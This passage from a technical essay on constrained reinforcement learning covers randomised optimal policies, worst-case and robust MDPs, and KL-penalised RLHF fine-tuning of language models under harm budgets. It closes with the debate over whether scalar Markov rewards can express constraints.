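1. The machine begins by alternating, so x̄ = (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0).
2. The reward is now −1/12 for *start*, −1/6 for *pause*, 1/4 for *continue* and 0 for *wait*. Continuing forever earns 1/12, waiting 0 and alternating −1/9, so the machine continues forever.
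3. The average is now exactly x*, so the reward is 0 for every action and all policies tie.

If the machine then chooses to continue forever again, the next reward favours alternating and brings the average back to x*. The reward contains the least information exactly when the average equals x*, and only changes in the reward keep the average there.

This objective has a single optimum, and x* can be any point of the polytope, so a designer can single out any randomised policy. But the designer has to accept an objective that isn't a sum of fixed rewards and an algorithm whose guarantee covers only the average.

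### Judging a policy by its worst case

A randomised policy can also be the only optimum if the designer judges each policy by its worst case, meaning the lowest of several returns. If each return is linear in the occupancy measure, their minimum is concave, though not strictly, so a unique randomised optimum is possible but not guaranteed. The constrained problem has this form, because it chooses the policy π that maximises the lowest value of L(π, λ) over all multipliers λ ≥ 0.

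The transitions can be uncertain too. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes an agent that goes from a start state to a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth 0, and then back to the start. One action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p is unknown and the worst value counts, always taking the first action earns 0, because p could be 0. Always taking the second also earns 0, because p could be 1. If the agent takes the first action with probability q, it reaches the good state with a probability of at least min(q, 1 − q), so the fair coin toss is the only best memoryless policy. (An agent with memory could try one action and learn from the result.)

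### Language models with a KL penalty

In a large current application, the concave term is part of the design from the start. Developers often fine-tune a language model on a learned reward that reflects people's judgements of its answers, and subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the fine-tuned model π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)),

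where π₀ is the reference model and β the weight of the penalty. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) contains a short proof that the best model is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One obtains the formula by setting the derivative of the objective for each answer to 0, and the solution is unique because the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave.

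Developers may also want to limit the average harmfulness of the answers, or require a minimum average score on a second reward. Subtracting the cost, weighted by a multiplier λ, from the reward leaves the form of the solution unchanged, so each λ determines exactly one model. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses this to reduce the constrained problem to a search for λ, and shows that the constrained optimum is unique.

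A case with two answers shows how this differs from the tie. The risky answer has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cautious answer has reward 0 and cost 0. The reference model gives each answer with probability 1/2, and the budget is 1/4. The right multiplier is then 1 + β log 3.

| Weight β | Right multiplier | Probability of the risky answer if λ is 0.01 too low | Probability if λ is 0.01 too high |
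|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.110 | 0.269 | 0.232 |
| 0.01 | 1.011 | 0.475 | 0.109 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 |

With a strong penalty, a small error in the multiplier causes a small violation. As the penalty weight β shrinks, the problem approaches the unregularised one, in which any error sends the model to one extreme.

If the model is a neural network, though, the multiplier determines the policy only in theory. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the problem is no longer concave in the network's parameters, so practical methods rely on primal-dual updates. The rewards are also estimates, and errors in them carry over to the multiplier.

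*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) avoids retraining by applying the limits while the model generates text. At each step, it reweights the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, and the best reweighting is again unique for given multipliers. The paper gives an explicit formula for the multipliers, based on derivatives at λ = 0. The formula is a linear approximation, so it is probably least reliable when the limits require large multipliers.

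In all these cases, the unique policy is optimal for the penalised problem. Whether it is also the policy the designer wants depends on whether staying close to the reference model is a goal in itself or only a way to stabilise training.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Critics of the reward hypothesis treat budgets as a counterexample. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints on value. But he also finds support for it as research advice, because progress on single-reward methods also helps with constrained problems. He argues that researchers should understand simple problems thoroughly before turning to more complex ones.

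Skalse and Abate prove that when policies are ranked by their expected returns under several rewards, a scalar Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of those returns. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the smallest return, putting one reward strictly before another, and counting how many returns reach a threshold. They also show that, for discount factors of at least 1/2, no Markov reward can express the usual forms of risk aversion. Markov rewards fail to express a third class of tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Many of these failures are unrelated to randomisation.

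Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem is also an argument for weighted sums, so a defender of the hypothesis can reply that a ranking that isn't a weighted sum is flawed.

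The support reward makes any desired policy optimal, but so does a reward of 0 everywhere, and an agent that maximises the machine's support reward may still continue forever. Both facts weaken one of the two main defences of scalar reward against the problem with budgets, which is that a tie is enough.

The other answer is that the preference itself is at fault. Bowling and colleagues take roughly this position. They observe that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal, and claim only that goals satisfying their axioms can be expressed by a Markov reward. They answer the objection that people often violate such axioms by distinguishing a goal from a person's behaviour in pursuing it.

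The machine example gives some support to this answer. Suppose the designer carries out the constrained optimum by tossing a fair coin once at the start, and the coin selects "continue forever". The designer now faces a cost of 1/2 and ranks continuing forever below alternating. If the designer applies the budget again after the toss, the machine should alternate. A designer who always reapplies the budget never continues forever, and so loses the benefit of the coin. Independence rules out such reversals.

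The critic can reply that a budget on average cost makes sense when costs really do average out. An operator of 100 machines with a shared energy supply may care only about their total consumption. If 50 machines alternate and 50 continue forever, the total cost is 25, an average of 1/4 per machine, and no machine randomises. The defender can accept this and define a single history-based reward for the whole fleet, which rewards total work and subtracts a large penalty if the total cost exceeds 25. Deterministic plans that keep within the budget are then optimal. But this differs from the original problem if machines can fail at random, because the total cost then varies from run to run, and penalising every overrun is stricter than limiting the expected total.
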